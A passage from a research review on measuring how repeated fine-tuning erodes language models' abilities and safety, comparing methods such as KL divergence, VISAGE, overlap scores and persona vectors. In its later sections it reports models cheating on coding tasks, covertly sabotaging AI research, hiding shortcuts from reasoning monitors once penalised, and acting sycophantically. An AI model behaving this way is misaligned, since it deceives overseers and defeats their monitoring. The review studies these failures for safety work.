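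Researchers nudged the weights in eight directions, replayed the training, and recorded how each margin responded. The resulting simple model of training predicted the effects of other small nudges with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest nudge they had tested. A measurement can therefore be very accurate for small changes and still fail to predict forgetting over a whole training run.

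They then settled for an upper limit on the probability of forgetting:

P ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

Here a is how far the margin stays above a boundary near zero in a trial run, V is the variance caused by the random order of the training examples, c is the largest effect of any one step, and R allows for changes in how the margin responds during training. The limit applies only if R is smaller than a. With a = 0.6, R = 0.2, V = 0.02 and c = 0.03, the limit is about 3.6%. Ignoring R would lower it to 0.1%.

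The full limit held in all 112 combinations of model, data and training settings, while a version that ignored R failed in 14. Most facts that didn't qualify for the full limit survived, so failing to qualify is only weak evidence that a fact will be lost. The computation the method needs also grows with the square of the number of training steps, and Su and Zhang tested runs of only 40 or 80 steps.

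### What ordinary benchmarks miss

Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but the result depends on which ones a developer chooses. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the news documents, its mathematics score fell from 50% to 24% and its instruction-following score from 81% to 66%. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, fell only from 54% to 52%.

The skills that declined most were generally those the model had gained after its original training on text. The correlation between a skill's earlier gain and its later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. A developer who checked only general knowledge and reasoning could therefore miss most of the damage.

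Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) combined 28 benchmarks in *CapTrack* to look for a wider range of losses. They grouped their measurements by what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They then trained seven models, with up to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material.

After legal training, the performance of a Qwen3 model with 80 billion weights fell by 16.4% across languages. Two common benchmarks did not show this drop. The model's score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. All three changes are percentages of the original scores.

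Supervised training on example answers did the most harm. On average, it reduced the Llama models' performance across languages by 29.4% and their ability to keep track of a conversation by 16.6%. It also made the Gemma models' answers 39.3% less verbose. Some users might welcome that, so not every change that *CapTrack* detects is a loss. Preference training with DPO did less damage and sometimes repaired damage from supervised training. The Llama models' instruction-following scores were 13.5% below the original after supervised training, but only 1.7% below after a round of DPO.

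### Which measurements have been tested over many rounds?

| Measurement | Longest sequence in which researchers compared it with general ability | What the training changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 10,000 edits | Facts |
| Perplexity | 107 edits | Facts |
| *CapTrack* | Two stages of training | Legal and medical skills |
| KL from the original model | One new task | Skills and knowledge from documents |
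| Circuit overlap | One new task | Chemistry skills |

The measurements with the longest records are therefore suited to detecting gross damage. KL divergence from the original model is the best candidate for ranking milder losses, but researchers have tested it only after a single new task. A developer who tracks KL over many revisions should measure it from the original model, because divergence from a moving reference can fall even as a model collapses. The developer should also test abilities directly.

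## Which measurements predict loss of alignment?

Tests of general ability can't replace tests of alignment. Llama-2's MMLU score fell only from 46.1 to 44.8 over SafeAnchor's three unprotected rounds of training, while its safety score fell by more than half. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B, whose MMLU score fell from 56.3 to 54.9 while its safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2.

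A developer can look for signs of drift in a model's weights, activations or answers. Nearly all the evidence below comes from safety training, and most of it concerns refusals of harmful requests, though the work on activations also covers character traits. None of these studies tested a measurement on a long series of value edits.

### Why harmless training should leave safety alone

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain why training on harmless material so often weakens safety. They treat a safety skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, as the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. If the original model is already ideal, which they assume, the loss of skill equals the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one on the safety prompts. For a small weight change Δθ,

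loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which SafeAnchor also uses to find its safety directions. F has a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, so a change in the weights does serious harm along a few directions and almost none along the rest.

If training moved the weights in a random direction, a step of length η in a model with n weights would cause an expected loss of η²tr(F)/2n. If safety depended on 1,000 directions among 3 billion, only about one part in 3 million of the step's squared length would lie along them. Under these assumptions, harmless training should hardly ever damage safety.

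Real training follows the gradient of its loss rather than moving at random, and some gradients point along the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues focus more on training that avoids those directions at first and drifts into them later.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let x matter only to the new task and y only to safety, and let the training loss be −x + 0.2xy. Both weights start at zero, where the quickest way to lower the loss is to raise x and leave y alone. But once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the loss, so training starts to lower it. After training for time t, x has risen by about t and y has fallen by about 0.1t². If the safety loss is y², it is about 0.01 at t = 1 and 0.16 at t = 2.

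Springer and colleagues prove a general version under three conditions. Safety depends on a small set of directions, the first gradient g nearly avoids them, and the curvature of the training loss turns later steps towards them with a strength of at least γ. If the initial overlap is small enough to ignore, the safety loss early in training is then at least about

γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If damage grew this way throughout a run, the damage measured one tenth of the way through would be only 1/10,000 of the final amount.

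Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable", but this is true only where the third condition holds. They didn't measure γ in a real model because doing so would take too much compute. They also didn't test experimentally whether the loss grows with the fourth power of time.

### How well does the overlap score work?

They did test a simpler predictor, the *Overlap Score*, which applies the first formula to a finished weight change:

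OS = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀF(R vec(ΔW))

Here vec(ΔW) is the change in one weight matrix written as a list, and R is a random projection that compresses the list to 4,096 numbers. F is estimated from the gradients on 100 safe answers. A high score means training moved the weights in directions that strongly affect those answers.

They trained two small models on seven datasets, gave the models 520 harmful requests, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

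| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 arithmetic problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
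| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the bad advice and the openly harmful examples had much higher overlap scores than the harmless datasets. But a person reading the data could have separated these groups too. The more useful test is the set of 100 ordinary instructions selected because their gradients resemble those of harmful examples. Training on these instructions made both models much more harmful, yet their overlap score did not clearly differ from those of the harmless datasets. The score therefore failed on harmful data that looks ordinary, which is where a developer would most need it. They suggest that the random projection added noise, or that the instructions were too varied.

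With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. This is a serious limitation because developers often use LoRA for repeated changes, as in SafeAnchor.

The score also can't be computed until the weight change is finished, so it can replace a safety test but can't warn a developer before training. It uses the original model's F, although the paper argues that the sensitive directions rotate as the model trains. SafeAnchor's results fit that argument, since the method protected safety less well when the directions weren't updated. An overlap score based on the first model would probably become less reliable over many revisions.

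### Safety that holds and then drops

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, changed models' weights deliberately to see how far they could go before safety failed. They chose a random direction d, scaled it to match the length of each layer's weights, and tested the model with weights

θ + αd

At α = 0.1, each layer has moved by 10% of its own length. Each altered model was tested on 80 harmful requests to count how many it failed to refuse.

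Peng and colleagues tested four models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families. All four stayed about as safe as the original within a certain distance of the original weights. Beyond that distance, attack success rose almost like a step. The researchers call the safe region a *safety basin*. The models could still write fluently outside it. Scores on three MMLU subjects, by contrast, were highest at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

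If repeated training follows this pattern, a steady attack success rate is a poor guide to how close the model is to the edge of the basin. Suppose the basin ends at α = 0.18 and each revision moves the model another 0.05 in the same direction. Attack success might be 1% after each of the first three revisions and 90% after the fourth.

The *VISAGE* score is meant to show the danger earlier by testing the surroundings of a model as well as the model itself:

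VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success at α)

with α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Averaging over three random directions gave stable results. At 20 steps per direction and 80 requests per step, that takes about 4,800 answers.

The formula leaves out altered models that fail completely, so it measures the basin's average depth and can miss its width. A model that refused everything up to α = 0.4 and nothing beyond would score 100, even if the cutoff were 0.1 instead. Peng and colleagues propose a separate measure of width as future work.

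The test of VISAGE as a predictor compared only two models. Llama-2, which scored 85 to Vicuna's 73, held up slightly better after training on ten harmful examples, with an attack success rate of 90% against 95%. But chance alone would rank two models correctly half the time, and both had lost nearly all their safety.

Bach and colleagues provide a better test. In their experiment on which harmless examples erode safety, they also recorded VISAGE and the KL divergence between each trained model and the original.

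| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | KL | Attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | KL | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 0 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 65.5 | 0.17 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 0.06 | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 57.0 | 0.23 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 0.14 | 15.1% |

Within each model, both measurements ranked the results correctly. VISAGE may also give an early warning, since the mildest training lowered Qwen's score by 13 points while attack success rose by less than 4.

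Neither measurement predicted loss of alignment across models. Qwen started with the higher VISAGE score but lost more safety than Llama in every comparison. Llama's attack success rate reached 15% at a KL of 0.14, while Qwen's was below 6% at 0.17. Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model, so their VISAGE scores may not be comparable between models. A developer tracking revisions can avoid this problem by comparing a model only with its own earlier versions, using the same range of α.

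A deeper weakness is that VISAGE tests random directions, which training doesn't follow. Peng and colleagues note that the path of fine-tuning is nearly perpendicular to a random direction. A model's basin could therefore be wide in most directions but narrow in the direction of the next revision.

In the sequences that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran, most of the safety loss came in the first round, so they don't show a long plateau followed by a drop either. The basin is a reason to distrust a flat trend, but it doesn't predict when a real sequence will fail.

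### Measuring a trait inside the model

*Persona vectors* are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. To find one, a developer gives the model two kinds of instruction, one to show the trait and one to avoid it, and collects its answers. The developer then averages the activations in one layer over each set of answers and subtracts:

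v = average with the trait − average without it

To measure drift, the developer runs the same ordinary prompts through the model before and after training and finds how far the average activation h has moved along v:

shift = (h_after − h_before) · v/‖v‖

Suppose activations have two components. Sycophantic answers average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1), so v is (2, 0). If training moves the average on ordinary prompts from (1.2, 0.5) to (1.8, 2.5), the shift towards sycophancy is 0.6. The second component has moved by 2.0, but v doesn't measure that change, so the developer would need a vector for a different trait to detect it.

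*Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises the 2025 experiments as showing that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues' defence supports the claim about control, since adding an "evil" vector during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment. *PERSONA* (2026) found that adding more of a vector steadily strengthened its trait and subtracting it suppressed the trait, though the effects were uneven for some traits. Both of these results come from steering a model with a vector, which is different from using the vector to forecast what training has done.

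When a model's values are revised repeatedly, the vector also has to keep its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that it may. The researchers extracted vectors for four traits throughout the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, and even the early vectors could still steer the finished model after instruction and preference training. However, the directions kept changing before they settled, and the experiment didn't include a series of later value revisions.

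In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested the method on a much wider range of traits (53) in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait *natural* if the model already showed it strongly, *steerable* if adding the vector brought it out, and *intractable* if neither was true.

| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable | No vector found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
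| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5 | 1 |

The trait with no vector was "evil". The usual method needs examples of evil answers, and gpt-oss-20b refused to write any. Zeng and colleagues instead took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model, which did bring out the trait in the original. Still, the model's safety training made the usual method fail on one of the traits that a safety team would most want to monitor.

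All nine traits concerning work as an agent, including "ethical", were natural in both models. A developer would worry about such a trait getting weaker. Zeng and colleagues only added vectors, so their results don't show whether a backward shift along the "ethical" vector would predict less ethical behaviour.

Vectors for different traits can also overlap. *PERSONA* reports that the vectors for opposite traits point in strongly opposed directions. If the vectors for optimism and sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.6, a model that moved one unit towards optimism alone would also appear to have moved 0.6 units towards sycophancy. A developer who sees a shift should read the model's answers before deciding which trait has changed.

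### What refusal tests leave out

Testing a model's answers directly avoids these problems of interpretation, but a test covers only the situations that its designers included.

*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) presents DriftCheck, a test made up of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless one-line prompts. It measures how often the model refuses the harmful prompts and how toxic its answers are. The harmless prompts come from MMLU, and one asks which planet is called the Red Planet. Even a very overcautious model would answer that, so DriftCheck would miss the kind of overcaution that safety examples caused in Mistral. One-line prompts also can't test how a model behaves in a long conversation or when it uses tools.

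Scoring can also introduce errors. Peng and colleagues detected refusals by looking for certain phrases. When they gave the unaligned Llama-2 the chat model's prompt format, it repeated parts of the system prompt, which the detector counted as refusals. System prompts also affect safety itself. Removing the default one lowered an early Mistral model's VISAGE score from 74 to 21, so developers have to use the same prompt when comparing versions.

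A fixed set of attacks can also become outdated. Peng and colleagues found that jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's safety training, were very sensitive to small random changes in the weights. Attack success could therefore fall after a revision only because the attacks were built for the earlier weights. New attacks built for the revised model might work as well as the old ones did.

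### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

Moral-choice questions cover more than refusals, but they mainly measure what a model says is right. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that a model can understand safety rules when asked about them and still break them during a task.

Suppose a model earns 1 point in training for completing a task. A model that follows the rules succeeds 50% of the time, and one that breaks them succeeds 90% of the time. A monitor catches 20% of violations and deducts 1 point for each. Following the rules then earns 0.5 points on average, while breaking them earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so training favours violations. If the model can tell ethical questions from real tasks, further alignment training might improve only its answers to the questions.

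Baum's argument is theoretical, but an experiment by Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research shows why the setting of a test matters. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks later attempted sabotage while working as a coding agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but a developer who ran only those tests would have learned little about how it behaved as a coding agent.

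A model's score on a moral-choice set can also stay the same when its answers change. For example, a model could become stricter about lying and more lenient about theft but keep the same accuracy. Recording the answers by topic, as Bhatia and colleagues do, would reveal both shifts.

### Looking for what nobody listed

In an open-ended audit, investigators explore a model's behaviour without a fixed list of questions. For example, Anthropic's researchers read transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research after objecting to an experiment. For each behaviour, they considered what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, and how it acted in similar runs. Unlike a refusal rate, this kind of analysis can distinguish a model that didn't notice a harm from one that noticed and went ahead.

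Audits can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 1,000, investigators who read 200 random transcripts have an 82% chance of never seeing it. Audit results are also hard to compare between versions of a model unless investigators repeat the same searches.

Automatic raters can read far more responses than people can. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* used them to look for various behaviours in responses to 50,000 user prompts, alongside tests of refusals, cheating and whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The paper warns that many of the raters' flags are probably false. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in 50 of the 50,000 responses, and a rater catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, for a total of about 550 flags. If the behaviour then doubles to 100 cases, the total rises only to about 600. People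 would have to check a sample of the flags to see that the behaviour had doubled.

Raters also need someone to name the behaviour first, which is why OpenAI's release tests didn't detect GPT-4o's sycophancy. Adding a sycophancy test afterwards helps detect that trait, but not other traits that nobody has listed.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a newer method that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. If it works across successive revisions, it could help a developer remove the cause of a drift instead of training against each symptom. But someone still has to choose which trait to track.

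### When training spoils the signal

A good measurement can become useless if training changes the signal it depends on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on its new model. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

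According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

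Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, the model took 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled while a developer counting the incriminating terms saw a large improvement.

If a developer retrains a model whenever it fails a particular safety test, the model may gradually come to pass that test over many revisions without improving elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Claude on dilemmas that resembled their test. SafeAnchor's 200 monitoring requests carry this risk too, because a poor result on them triggers more training. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of both training and the decision to retrain, and by replacing those tests from time to time.

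### How the measurements compare

| Measurement | What it may predict | Evidence | Tested over a sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Little about alignment | Stayed nearly flat while safety fell in two models (Guo and colleagues) | Yes, three rounds |
| KL from the original model | Rise in attack success within one model | Three selections of data on two models (Bach and colleagues) | No |
| Overlap Score | Harmfulness after training all the weights | Seven datasets on two small models, with one important miss and no clear link under LoRA (Springer and colleagues) | No |
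| VISAGE before training | How easily later training will break safety | Correct order for two models (Peng and colleagues), wrong order for two others (Bach and colleagues) | No |
| Fall in VISAGE after training | Rise in attack success within one model | Three selections of data on two models (Bach and colleagues) | No |
| Gradient size of training examples | Which harmless examples erode safety | Selecting by gradient lowered attack success in three models (Bach and colleagues) | Yes, four tasks |
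| Shift along a persona vector | Change in the matching trait | Experiments on narrow fine-tuning, as *Where is the Mind?* summarises them | No |
| Refusal tests | Refusal of similar requests | Direct measurement (Guo and colleagues; Ruellan and Benavides-Prado) | Yes, up to five rounds |
| Moral-choice questions | Stated judgements, less reliably conduct | Single edits (Huang and colleagues) | No |
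| Open-ended audits | Behaviour missing from fixed tests | Individual transcripts (Anthropic) | No |
| Shortcuts mentioned in written reasoning | Cheating, unless training penalises the mentions | One small training run (Google) | No, tracked within one run |
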